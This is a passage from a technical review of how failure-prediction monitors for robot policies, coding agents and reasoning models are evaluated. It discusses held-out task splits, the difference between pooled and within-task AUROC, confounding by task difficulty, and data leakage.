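Testing each task both as seen and as unseen removes the difference in difficulty without needing an unfitted score. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this with π0.5 on six tasks from VLABench, another simulated benchmark. They split the tasks into three seen and three unseen in all 20 possible ways, so each task was seen in ten splits and unseen in ten. Their monitors had to detect when noise, blur, a colour shift or black patches had altered the camera image, rather than predict failure, but the design would work for both.

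On the task Add Condiment, in which the robot picks up a condiment and pours it over a dish, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.976 when it was fitted on data that included the task and 0.761 when it was not. These figures score each of the policy's replanning steps separately. The method's score also fell on the other five tasks, and Bhardwaj and colleagues call this a memorisation pattern. Task difficulty cannot explain the fall, because the test task is the same in both cases. Overfitting to particular runs might explain part of it, since the paper describes no separate test runs for the seen tasks.

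SAFE-MLP generalized much better to unseen tasks. Its average step-level score, with the three tasks in each group pooled, rose from 0.917 on seen tasks to 0.935 on unseen ones, but its score within each of the six tasks fell by 0.001 to 0.026. The pooled score can rise while every per-task score falls because it also compares steps from different tasks. The change in pooled score from seen to unseen tasks can therefore have the wrong sign even when the study uses every possible split.

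### How much three held-out tasks can show

Most studies use far fewer splits than that. Three random draws of three tasks from LIBERO-10 cover 6.6 different tasks on average, leaving about a third of the suite untested. The chance that no task appears in more than one of the three test sets is only about 1%, and any two splits share at least four of the seven tasks used to fit the monitor. The standard deviation across such splits is therefore a poor guide to how the monitor would do on ten other tasks. On SimplerEnv, each split holds out one of four tasks for each of two robots, and Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.528 on unseen tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.320.

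A small standard deviation can be just as misleading. VLA-TUG's score on unseen tasks varied by 20.9 points across the LIBERO-10 splits, which held out different tasks, but by only 0.6 points across the three new-signature runs. All three runs used the same 56 test tasks, as Podolinsky and colleagues point out, so the 0.6 reflects refitting and reshuffling rather than the choice of tasks.

There are 120 ways to hold out three of the ten tasks in LIBERO-10. One SAFE monitor typically trains in under a minute, so running all 120 splits would take about two hours once the settings are fixed. The result would then no longer depend on which three tasks were chosen, though it would still be based on only ten tasks.

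Unseen tasks may also closely resemble seen ones. The real-arm tasks in *SAFE* include placing a lid on a pot and taking it off. If a random split holds out one of the two, the other remains in the fitting data five times out of six. A monitor could then be tested on the same lid, pot and gripper movements it was fitted on, even though the task counts as unseen.

When Huang and colleagues gave ActProbe the wrong instruction at test time, its AUROC fell much less if the instruction came from a related task. On RoboCasa tasks that involve opening doors or drawers, AUROC was 0.830 with the right instruction, 0.782 with one from another opening task, 0.706 with no instruction and 0.491 with one from an unrelated kind of task. A truly unfamiliar instruction might therefore harm the monitor's performance more than having no instruction.

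### Tasks new to the monitor but not to the policy

In most of these experiments, the policy has already trained on the tasks that are new to the monitor. *SAFE* uses policies already fine-tuned on LIBERO. Podolinsky and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T on demonstrations of all eight of their real tasks, then held out one task at a time from the monitor. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe their unseen tasks as outside the policy's training distribution, but their π0.5 checkpoint had been fine-tuned on all ten main VLABench tasks, with 500 demonstrations of each.

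These tests match one realistic use, in which an engineer teaches the policy a new task from demonstrations and keeps the old monitor. But the argument for general-purpose monitors concerns instructions that are new to both the policy and the monitor, and a policy may behave quite differently on those. When Bhardwaj and colleagues left a familiar scene unchanged and named a different fruit in the instruction, their policy still reached for the original fruit in all ten runs. Its activations on a familiar task may reflect a memorised routine. A monitor that recognises departures from that routine may have no such routine to compare against on a task the policy never practised.

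The real-arm experiment in *SAFE* comes closer to the intended use, because the policy had no extra training on the 13 tasks. It had already learned from DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations that may include similar tasks. The best monitor had an AUROC of 0.642 on tasks it had not seen.

Huang and colleagues also applied monitors fitted in simulation to a real humanoid robot that had to pick up a pear or a milk carton, neither of which appeared in the simulated runs. They counted a trial as correct if the monitor raised an alarm on a failure or stayed silent on a success. ActProbe was correct in 11 of 24 trials, SAFE-MLP in 5 and the plan-agreement score in 1. A coin toss would be correct in 12 on average. The alarm thresholds also came from simulation, so these counts may understate how well the monitors ranked the runs, but a user could not have relied on the alarms.

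Testing on held-out tasks also leaves it unclear what a successful monitor has detected. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE-MLP flags 40% of failures after the first step, before the robot has had time to make a mistake. An alarm that early can reflect only the task, the starting state or the policy's first plan. A monitor may also be able to infer how difficult a new task is, and that alone can raise its score when a test pools several tasks.

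## The case for comparing runs of the same task

A monitor can still rank runs by difficulty when whole tasks are held out, because new hard tasks often share visible features with old ones, such as a long instruction or a cluttered scene. Researchers who raise this objection want failed runs compared only with successful runs of the same task by the same policy. Analysts can make this comparison on seen or unseen tasks, because it changes how they score the monitor and not how they fit it. Nearly all the evidence comes from language models, which are easy to run many times on one task.

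### Difficulty on held-out questions

Question difficulty can contribute to a predictor's measured accuracy even when the training and test sets share no questions, as a study of mathematical reasoning shows. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three language models as they answered 86 questions, 43 from a benchmark's easiest level and 43 from its hardest. Each model answered each question three times, and all answers to a question stayed on one side of the split. A logistic regression using only the first 20% of each answer predicted whether it was correct, with AUROCs of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 for the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

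The published accuracies are enough to calculate how well a question's difficulty level alone predicts wrong answers. The largest model answered 96% of the easy questions and 48% of the hard ones correctly, so 93% of its wrong answers and 33% of its right ones came from hard questions. Scoring hard questions 1 and easy ones 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.93 − 0.33)/2 = 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.78 for the smallest model and 0.84 for the middle one, and on the middle model this level-only score beats the monitor. The activations also contain information about the level. At the same early point, a measure of how many directions they spread over separated easy from hard questions with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95.

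The monitor may still detect something about individual answers, particularly in the two models where it predicts better than difficulty level alone. It may also pick up finer differences in difficulty within each level. Masoomi and colleagues could not settle this by comparing answers to the same question, because each question had only three answers, and for most questions these were all right or all wrong.

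Task difficulty is predictable for coding agents too. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor by Ge and colleagues that used only fixed properties of a software issue. It reached an AUROC of 0.841 on held-out issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and 0.786 when it used only the text of the issue.

### Two parts of the pooled score

Pooled AUROC counts every pair of one failure and one success, whichever tasks they come from. Suppose task u has P_u failed runs and N_u successful ones. There are (ΣP_u)(ΣN_u) pairs in total, and in ΣP_uN_u of them both runs belong to the same task. The share of same-task pairs is

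w = ΣP_uN_u / [(ΣP_u)(ΣN_u)]

An average over all pairs equals the averages over the two groups, weighted by their sizes:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

The within-task figure here weights every pair equally, so tasks with many runs and a failure rate near 50% count most. If the data come from several policies, each combination of task and policy counts as a separate task, so a cross-task pair may differ in task, policy or both.

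Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the identity with two issues from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each ten times and solved the first nine times and the second once. A run-blind predictor gives every run of the first issue a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the second 0.9. The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 pairs:

| Pairs | Number | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
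| Failure on the second issue, success on the first | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Failure on the first issue, success on the second | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Both runs on the same issue | 1 × 9 + 9 × 1 = 18 | 9 (all ties) |

Pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90, and within-task AUROC is exactly 0.50. In the identity, w is 0.18 and cross-task AUROC is 81/82.

The weight w shrinks as tasks are added. If K tasks have the same number of runs each, w equals 1/K times the share of outcome variance that lies within tasks, so it cannot exceed 1/K. At least 90% of the pairs in a pooled LIBERO-10 score therefore compare different tasks, as do at least two thirds of the pairs when the test covers three held-out tasks. In one corpus in the study, which has ten attempts at each of 500 issues, w is 0.00068. Raising within-task AUROC there from 0.5 to 1 without changing the cross-task ranking would raise the pooled score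 by only 0.0003.

If every task has equal numbers of failures and successes, as in *SAFE*'s real-arm experiments, knowing a task's difficulty gives no advantage on cross-task pairs either.

### Repeated runs by coding agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used four public collections of repeated runs. The largest has 80,036 attempts at 3,591 coding tasks by three Llama-3 models using a program called SWE-agent. SWE-rebench has 67,074 attempts at 6,306 tasks by a single model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. LiveClawBench covers 17 models and 134 tasks in ten domains, and Latent Programming Horizons has two open models attempting each of 500 software issues ten times. More than 99.93% of the pairs of runs in these collections involve different tasks or different models.

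The study's own monitors use features of the first few turns of a run, such as message length, error words, repetition and word frequencies. All runs of a task went into the same fold, so no monitor was tested on a task it had trained on. Both kinds of AUROC are computed from the same predictions, so any gap between them comes only from which pairs of runs are compared.

As a reference, the study uses a difficulty oracle, which scores each run by the failure rate of its task and model. For the pooled score, the oracle leaves out the run being scored, so that the run's outcome doesn't affect its own score. Within a task, it includes every run in the failure rate. If it left out the run being scored, a failed run would have one fewer failure among the remaining runs than a successful run would, so every failed run would score lower than every successful one and AUROC would be 0.

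| Predictor | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty oracle | SWE-agent | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Issue text and repository name | SWE-agent | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Monitor after 2 turns | SWE-agent | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Monitor after 5 turns | SWE-agent | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Monitor after 10 turns | SWE-agent | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| Monitor after 20 turns | SWE-agent | 0.746 | 0.653 |
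| Monitor after 2 to 20 turns | SWE-rebench | 0.660 to 0.672 | 0.494 to 0.501 |
| Monitor | LiveClawBench | 0.732 to 0.752 | 0.498 to 0.542 |

The oracle reached 0.945 without observing the run, but a monitor facing a new task could not copy it, because the oracle uses the outcomes of other runs of that task. The run-blind predictor that reads only the issue text and repository name is closer to what such a monitor could do, and it scored far lower. The gap between the two AUROC columns is better evidence that real monitors rely on difficulty. On the SWE-agent runs, part of the gap may come from monitors telling the three Llama models apart. SWE-rebench has only one model, and the gap there is still 0.16 to 0.18.

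Monitors built by other groups did no better early in a run. Automata, which reduces a run to a path through a small set of states, had a published AUROC of 0.799 on complete SWE-agent runs, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got 0.806 from their reconstruction. After one turn, the reconstruction scored 0.565 pooled and 0.507 within tasks. EarlyEval reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500, because all runs of a task look the same at that point. The within-task score was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and stayed below 0.58 even at the end of the run, when the pooled score reached 0.77.

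Internal activations did not help much either. Linear probes fitted after one to ten turns had an average within-task AUROC of 0.509 for one open model and 0.513 for the other, although the code repository could be identified almost perfectly from the same activations. The test on the second model had enough data to detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 but could have missed a weaker signal, such as 0.53, so the study describes the early signal as weak rather than absent.

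The signal grows as a run proceeds. Among the 63,657 SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Both figures cover the same runs, so the rise cannot come from short runs dropping out.

Failures were also easier to detect in weaker models. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the rank correlation between a model's ability and within-task AUROC was −0.66. The weakest model had an AUROC of 0.832, and the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. The figures for single models are very uncertain because LiveClawBench has only about 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 60 per model. The pattern was weaker in the SWE-agent runs, where the AUROC after ten turns was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest.

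### The first tokens of a reasoning model

Researchers have also reported that a reasoning model's activations predict, within a few tokens, whether its final answer will be right. One published probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 from the first four tokens. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt that experiment from public data containing 256 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems. On a sample of eight answers per problem, the probe's AUROC at the fourth token was 0.849. Bulut then tested it within individual problems, using all 256 answers to each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers. The average within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval of 0.466 to 0.527, and it was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points Bulut checked, up to token 512.

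The two figures come from different sets of answers, but those 22 problems contain 94% of all the wrong answers, so the within-problem test covered most of the failures. The pooled score also fell quickly, to 0.586 by token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32 onward. Bulut attributes this to the earliest activations still carrying information about the prompt, including how hard the problem is, which fades as the model writes. A signal that an answer is going wrong would more likely grow as the model writes.

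A predictor needs very little information about difficulty to get a high pooled score. In a larger set of 192,315 answers by the model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut scored each answer by how often the other answers to the same problem were right. These scores had an AUROC of 0.873, even though for 92% of the problems each score was based on only one other answer.

Differences in question difficulty can dominate a score even when the measure involves no training. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured certainty from the probabilities that five reasoning models gave to their next tokens. One measure, the gap between the most probable token and the twentieth, averaged over the answer, ranked a right answer above a wrong one 80.1% of the time when the two came from different questions and 58.3% of the time when they came from the same question. About 99% of pairs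 came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC was 0.799. The measure has no training data that could leak, so this problem is separate from shared tasks or resets.

*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested fitted probes on held-out questions, with 32 answers to each question from four models. The probes read activations 15% of the way through an answer. Average AUROC fell from 0.68 across questions to 0.55 among answers to the same question on one mathematics benchmark, from 0.66 to 0.51 on another, and from 0.72 to 0.52 on logic puzzles.

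These comparisons can exaggerate the gap between scores across questions and scores within them. Scores across questions include questions that a model always or never answers correctly, which are the easiest to tell apart, while scores within questions have to leave them out. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with mixed outcomes, certainty's score for ranking questions by difficulty fell from 0.740 to 0.666. Its score within questions was 0.615, and the interval for the remaining difference included zero.

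### One run per model and issue

Public leaderboards usually publish one run per model on each issue. Such data contain no pairs of runs in which the same model failed and solved the same issue, so w is zero and within-task AUROC is undefined. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) looked for the next best comparison, between different models on the same issue.

The study used 3,492 runs by seven models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, and 994 of those runs failed. Its monitors predicted failure from word frequencies in the first 10, 20 or 40 steps, without access to the issue text or the model's name. Two reference predictors used no information from the run itself. Issue difficulty is the share of 16 other models that failed the issue, and model identity is the model's failure rate on other issues. The table gives AUROC for the 2,840 runs still going at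 step 20.

| Score | All pairs | Same issue | Same issue, weaker model failed | Same issue, stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model identity | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Monitor, last 8 steps | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.678 | 0.415 |
| Monitor, all steps so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

The monitors scored 0.61 on the same issue, apparently because they had learned to recognise each model's style of working, and with it the model's general ability. A monitor that detects failure should score above 0.5 whichever model failed. But when the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded, these monitors usually gave the higher failure score to the weaker model's run.

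Adding a monitor's score to issue difficulty and model identity left pooled AUROC essentially unchanged in all 18 versions that Shi and Assunção tried. For the monitor that read all steps so far, the change was −0.001, with a 90% interval from −0.003 to 0.000. Their monitors were mostly simple text classifiers, plus a few built on a small language model. The result is strong evidence about these monitors but weaker evidence about what a run contains, because a better monitor might find information that word frequencies miss.

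### Allocating effort and stopping runs

A score that reflects only difficulty can still help choose which tasks to attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs to see how many of 500 issues an agent could solve with a fixed number of tokens. Their allocation method, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution for the agent's chance of solving each issue. Each distribution starts as Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), where s and f are another model's successes and failures on that issue. At every turn, the method draws a value from each distribution, divides it by the issue's average token use, and attempts the issue with the highest result. It drops an issue once it is solved and lowers the estimate for an issue after a failed attempt.

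With 2 million tokens, the method solved 162 issues on one corpus, compared with 53 for round-robin, which takes the issues in turn. An ideal policy that knew the true success rates solved 173. Some of the advantage over round-robin comes from knowing each issue's average token use over all recorded runs, which let the method favour issues that needed few tokens. The method also had a good source for its starting estimates, because the two models' success rates on the issues had a correlation of 0.86. On SWE-rebench, where the estimates came from less similar models, the method solved more tasks when it started with no information (52.5 against 46.1).

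A monitor can supply difficulty estimates of this kind. Zhou and colleagues used certainty over the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many answers to generate for a question, and certainty over the last 500 to weight the votes for each answer. This cut generated tokens by 82% and raised accuracy slightly, from 78.7% to 79.5%, compared with always generating 256 answers and taking the most common one.

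Stopping a run is a different decision, because the alternative is usually another attempt at the same task or at one that looks equally promising. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues added Automata to the allocation method and let it stop runs after five turns. This solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer issues than allocation alone, depending on the budget, but the interval for every difference included zero. Stopping runs without the allocation method solved 17 to 49 fewer issues than allocation did, and was no better than round-robin.

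They then simulated monitors with chosen within-task AUROCs to find how accurate a monitor must be before stopping runs early helps. On one model's runs, the threshold was about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. When the simulated errors fell mostly on hard tasks, it was 0.90 to 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor made no difference until the budget reached 25 million. One likely reason the thresholds are so high is that allocation already avoids the issues that usually fail, which leaves fewer doomed runs to stop, while each false alarm throws away a solution. These thresholds apply to saving tokens in a replay. For a robot, the threshold would depend on how much worse a collision is than a needless stop.

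The difference between the two kinds of score is clearest when a failed run is retried. Shi and Assunção imagine a model that solves easy issues 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, with equal numbers of each. A score that flags every hard issue has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 and catches 90% of the failures, but retrying those issues succeeds only 10% of the time. The score misses the failures on easy issues, where a retry works 90% of the time.

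A retry could fix many of real agents' failures. In a collection of repeated runs by two Llama models, Shi and Assunção attribute 53% of the variation in outcomes to the issue and 42% to differences between runs. Only 4.6% came from particular models being better at particular issues, so switching models helps less than it seems to. The best single model solved 76.8% of the SWE-bench Verified issues, and 86.8% were solved by at least one model, but a gap that large can arise by chance when every model gets an attempt. Choosing a model in advance for each new issue gained only 0.4 points over always using the best one, with an interval that included zero.

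### Evidence that runs of one task do separate

Several studies have found much larger differences between successful and failed runs of the same task. The highest scores for agents come from *Divergent Paths*, by Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026). They ran three language models 50 times on each task from three benchmarks covering customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, and converted every action and environment response into a vector. For each task, they then trained a simple classifier on about 33 of the runs and tested it on the rest. The best of these classifiers had an average within-task AUROC of 0.77 to 0.95, depending on the benchmark and the model.

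These scores are much higher than those of the early coding monitors, partly because the classifiers read complete runs, including the last actions, and partly because they had labelled runs of the task being tested, which a monitor on a new task would not have. In customer service, for example, the successful runs may show which refund the task requires, and a classifier can then check whether a new run issued it.

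Gill and colleagues also trained a model, Precog-RM, that needs fewer labelled runs. It learns from many tasks to map runs into a space where successes and failures are separated. For a new task, it separately averages the positions of a few known successes and a few known failures, then scores a run by its distance from the two averages. With two labelled runs of each outcome, it matched the best per-task classifier with eight. Precog-RM was not trained on the test tasks, but it still cannot score runs of a task until someone has recorded at least one success and one failure on that task. An operator with a fixed set of tasks could easily meet that condition.

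A version for runs in progress gave useful but more modest results. At a 90% confidence threshold, it stopped 45% of customer-service runs, and its predictions were correct for 84% of them. It stopped 37% of function-calling runs and was correct for 90% of them. On medical diagnosis it was near chance. These accuracy figures are hard to compare with AUROC because guessing each task's more common outcome would be right more than half the time.

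Stopping runs early was useful in one case where predicting task difficulty alone could not have produced the same benefit. Gill and colleagues used Precog-RM during reinforcement learning with a method that runs each task 16 times and trains the model on the differences among those runs. The earlier runs supply the labelled examples, and the model learns nothing from a task on which every run ends the same way. The most cautious setting saved 10% of the computation without lowering the trained model's success rate. Another saved 47%, but raised the success rate from 20.8% to only 31.9%, compared with 35.0% for full training.

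Late in a run, scorers can also find a signal without labelled examples of the test task. He et al. trained scorers only on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. On new questions, scorers that read the last phase of the reasoning reached a within-question AUROC between 0.61 and 0.94, depending on the model and benchmark. Bulut tried something similar on early tokens, subtracting each problem's average activation before fitting the probe. The probe scored 0.490 at the fourth token and 0.556 at the thirty-second.

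Bulut also found that on three of the 22 problems, a probe fitted to that problem alone scored 0.78 to 0.92 at the fourth token. On two of the three, the right answers were four to six times as long as the wrong ones, which suggests that the model sometimes answered without reasoning. These three problems contain only 84 of the 2,178 wrong answers, so an average over problems can hide a failure that is easy to detect but rare.

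Within-task AUROC ignores tasks where every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Only 22 to 41% of task-model combinations in the four coding collections had both outcomes. This share depends on the number of attempts as well as on the tasks. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability q, the chance of seeing both outcomes in r attempts is 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. For q = 0.9, that is 27% with three attempts and 65% with ten.

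This exclusion can hide real detection. Suppose a robot drops the soup can in every run of one task, and a monitor raises an alarm each time the can falls. The monitor has detected the failure from the run itself, but the task has no successful runs to compare with, so the alarms do not count towards the within-task score. They do count towards the cross-task score, but a monitor that merely recognised the task would score just as well there. A high cross-task score can therefore reflect either ability, and a within-task score near 0.5 does not show that the monitor is useless on tasks where every run has the same outcome.

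### The same comparison for robots

Every run of a software issue starts from the same code, so comparing runs of one issue also holds the starting state fixed. Runs of one robot task can start from different resets. In the earlier invented example, hard resets fail 90% of the time and easy ones 10%, and three quarters of task A's resets are hard. Hard resets therefore account for 96% of task A's failures and 25% of its successes. A score that depends only on the reset has an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.96 − 0.25)/2 = 0.86 within task A, and the same within task B. Its AUROC falls to 0.50 only when the runs being compared start from the same reset.

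No robot study appears to have published that comparison for a failure predictor, though a few recent ones hold the task fixed. *WorldGuide* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for telling successful from failed runs of a single simulated task for a two-armed robot. But all the failures were timeouts, and a control that measured only progress through the task reached 0.972, so most of the separation may reflect how far the robot had got.

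Scores from physical robots are much lower. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) studies monitors that keep learning after deployment, using recordings from a real arm with four VLAs. On the first task, before anything changed, it reports average AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.68 for three monitors, with SAFE-MLP the highest. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports 0.70 for the best monitor on a task with cups. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.49 to 0.90, because there were only 14 failures to learn from. That monitor detected all six failures at the second cup but missed all four at the first.

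Rogers and colleagues came closest to holding the starting state fixed. To estimate OpenVLA's chance of recovery, they ran about 3,500 continuations from 838 states saved during 51 failed runs. When some continuations from a state succeeded and others failed, an analyst could also score each one with the monitor and check whether the failures scored higher than the successes. Restoring the first state of each run instead would give the within-reset comparison.

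Such an experiment needs many runs per reset and a policy that samples its actions. In the invented example, only about 65% of resets would produce both a success and a failure in ten runs, and the others would contribute nothing to the comparison.

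## How far scores fall when the same data are split more strictly

The four views disagree first about how much shared tasks and resets raise a score. An operator can ignore a point or two, but a rise of thirty points would make the score worthless for anything new. The most direct way to measure the rise is to score the same set of runs twice, once with a loose split that lets related runs land in both the fitting and the test data, and once with a strict split that keeps related runs on the same side. Comparing seen with unseen robot tasks does not isolate the effect of the split, because the test tasks change too.

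Only part of the fall in scores from a loose split to a strict one is due to leakage. A strict split also gives the monitor less varied data to learn from, as it did when Saeb and colleagues held out half their smartphone users, so the fall tends to overstate somewhat how much leakage inflated the scores.

### Coding agents: a gain that disappears

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) tested whether failure is easier to predict with a record of what each step of an agent's run relied on. Zhao linked every step to earlier steps that had touched the same files, web resources or database records, and summarized the links in four numbers, such as links per step and the length of the longest chain. Zhao then used logistic regression to predict failure, first from the size of the run alone (its counts of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents) and then from size plus the four numbers. The gain is the difference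 in AUROC between the two. Zhao computed it twice with five-fold cross-validation, first assigning runs to folds individually and then keeping all runs of a task in the same fold.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Gain, folds by run | Gain, folds by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 600 | 35 | +0.085 | −0.011 |
| tau-bench | 660 | 165 | +0.046 | +0.028 |
| Web navigation | 600 | 203 | −0.009 | −0.014 |
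| OpenHands | 600 | 574 | −0.004 | 0.000 |
| SWE-Gym | 376 | 376 | +0.142 | No test possible |
| tau2-bench | 278 | 278 | −0.015 | No test possible |

On the SWE-agent runs, the four numbers raised AUROC from 0.628 to 0.713 when the folds were split by run. When the folds were split by task, the gain disappeared, with only one of five repetitions showing an improvement. The gain also shrank with two larger baselines. When Zhao added the logarithm and the reciprocal of the step count to the size measures, the gain was +0.125 with folds by run and +0.006 with folds by task. When the baseline also included counts of reads, writes and tool calls, the gain fell from +0.065 to +0.010.

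These runs are an extreme case. Zhao took the first 600 runs from one file of a public collection, which probably explains why they cover only 35 tasks. Of the 600 runs, 540 failed, and all 60 successes came from five tasks. If every task had the same number of runs, a predictor that used only whether a run belonged to one of those five tasks would have an AUROC of about 0.98. A monitor could therefore raise its score a lot by using any feature that happened to identify those tasks.

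The same imbalance makes the strict result imprecise. With five tasks spread over five folds, each fold has successes from one task on average, so its score depends on whether that task's runs resemble the successes in the other four. In a version with a more flexible measure of run size, AUROC with folds by task was 0.433 without the four numbers and 0.446 with them, both below chance. The −0.011 does not establish a gain on new tasks, but it is also poor evidence that the true gain is zero.

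tau-bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents complete with database tools, kept about 60% of its gain. Its runs come from four language models with 165 runs each, apparently one per task. Across repeated splits the interval for the remaining +0.028 stays above zero, but those repetitions reshuffle the same 165 tasks. When Zhao resampled the tasks instead, the interval for even the larger gain ran from −0.005 to +0.100.

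SWE-Gym and tau2-bench have one run per task, so splitting by run already holds out whole tasks, and their scores cannot be used to measure leakage from repeated tasks. SWE-Gym's gain of +0.142 fell to −0.006 once the baseline included the logarithm and reciprocal of the step count, so it is not evidence of a gain that survives a strict split.

### The fall from 84.5% to 56.5%

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) studies probes that use a language model's activations on two replies to the same request to predict which one a person preferred. The leak has the same form as in failure prediction, although the task is different.

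In the first version of the paper, each pair of replies supplied one row of data containing the preferred reply's activations minus the rejected reply's, and a second row with the sign reversed. Kirin split the rows at random, so a row in the test data often had its mirror image in the fitting data. Reversing the sign of this probe's input exactly reverses its score, so a probe that had fitted one row correctly also got the other right. With this split, the probe reached 84.5% accuracy. The second version split the data by pair and reported 56.5%.

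The 84.5% and 56.5% accuracies were measured differently. The model runs its layers four times for each token, and the 84.5% used only the activations after the last pass, while the 56.5% used those from all four. The 56.5% test also cut off the ends of long conversations, where the replies are. This made the two inputs identical in 649 of the 8,000 test pairs, and the scoring rule counted every such tie as an error. With the ends restored and ties counted as half correct, accuracy is 60.6% using all four passes and 61.5% using only the last. The comparable fall is therefore 23 points, from 84.5% to 61.5%, rather than 28.

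The two versions differ in more than the split. Kirin reports that the first figure came from 1,000 examples, while the corrected probe trained on 32,000 pairs. More training data should help on new pairs, so a strict test of the original small probe might have shown an even larger fall. Kirin also found no record of how the first version shortened its inputs. The same kind of leak inflated earlier versions of a companion study, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), which now splits by question.

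### Leakage that lowers the score

In the first version of the preference study, a second probe labelled replies one at a time as preferred or rejected. It was right 21.75% of the time, far below chance. Kirin took this as evidence that preference exists only in the comparison between two replies. When the data are split by pair, the same kind of probe is right 54.9% of the time, so the result no longer supports that claim.

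The random split had again separated pairs, so 74% of test replies had their partner in the fitting data. The two texts in a pair share the entire conversation up to the last reply, which makes their activations similar, but their labels are opposite. A probe that labels a test reply by matching its conversation to one in the fitting data will therefore be wrong.

A short formula covers both probes. Let s be the share of test cases with a relative in the fitting data, c the accuracy on those cases, and a the accuracy on cases without one. Then

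accuracy under the loose split = (1 − s)a + sc

and the inflation is s(c − a), which is negative when c is below a. With s = 0.74 and a = 0.549, an accuracy of 21.75% implies c of about 0.10. If the overlap was the same for the other probe, its 84.5% implies c of about 0.93. Both probes seem to have remembered their training pairs well, and the arrangement of the labels decided whether that helped or hurt.

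Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, also found that the split changed measured accuracy, in this case for a probe that detects when a passage contradicts what a language model learned in training. The probe's training data contain each example in two versions, one with the conflict and one without. At one layer of the model, test accuracy was 0.244 when a random split separated the versions and 0.56 when they were kept together. The best layer reached about 0.88 under the strict split, so the method could work. Yen warns against choosing a layer based on accuracy from a leaky split.

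Robot researchers could create this pattern by accident. Suppose they balance their data by keeping one failed and one successful run from each reset, then divide the runs at random, with 80% for fitting. About 80% of test runs then have a partner with the opposite outcome in the fitting data. Suppose also that a monitor is right 70% of the time on new resets. When a test run has a partner in the fitting data, the monitor repeats the partner's outcome a quarter of the time, which is always wrong, and is otherwise right 70% of the time. Its measured accuracy is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 56%. The researchers would look for a bug if the score were 20%, but at 56% they would more likely conclude that the monitor is weak and drop it.

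### Strict splits that change little

In *Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters*, Brewster and Cluzel (2026) simulated networks of 5,000 components that switch each other on and off. Each of ten shocks altered the connections of 50 components. Using only eight components, a classifier had to identify which shock, if any, had hit the network. Brewster and Cluzel ran the simulation from ten starting states for each shock and for the undisturbed network, and kept the last ten states of each run.

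For the loose split, they divided these saved states at random, so states from the same run fell on both sides. For the strict split, they fitted the classifier on runs from five starting states and tested it on runs from the other five, with the same number of saved states in each part. The starting states were copies of one base state, with each component redrawn at random either half the time or always. The table gives accuracy for three ways of choosing the eight components.

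| Choice of components | Half redrawn (loose / strict) | All redrawn (loose / strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the best set | 0.960 / 0.945 | 0.944 / 0.931 |
| Most sensitive components | 0.714 / 0.694 | 0.697 / 0.692 |
| Random components | 0.364 / 0.362 | 0.354 / 0.351 |

Scores fall by at most two points, and part of the fall may come from training on five different runs instead of ten. The falls are probably small because runs from different starts often end the same way. In a typical undisturbed network, the runs settle into about five repeating patterns, and 71% of starts lead to the most common one. A classifier that has seen a few runs has therefore seen the end states of most others, so recognising one particular run adds little. This resemblance is not a flaw in the test, since runs from further new starts would end in the same patterns.

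However, accuracy here is measured on whole classes. The classifier labels many saved states from a class and takes the most common label, which can hide errors on single states, where leakage may have been larger.

When every run starts from exactly the same state, the ten runs for each shock are identical, so holding some of them out provides no new data to test on. The best sets of components reached an accuracy of 1.00 in this same condition.

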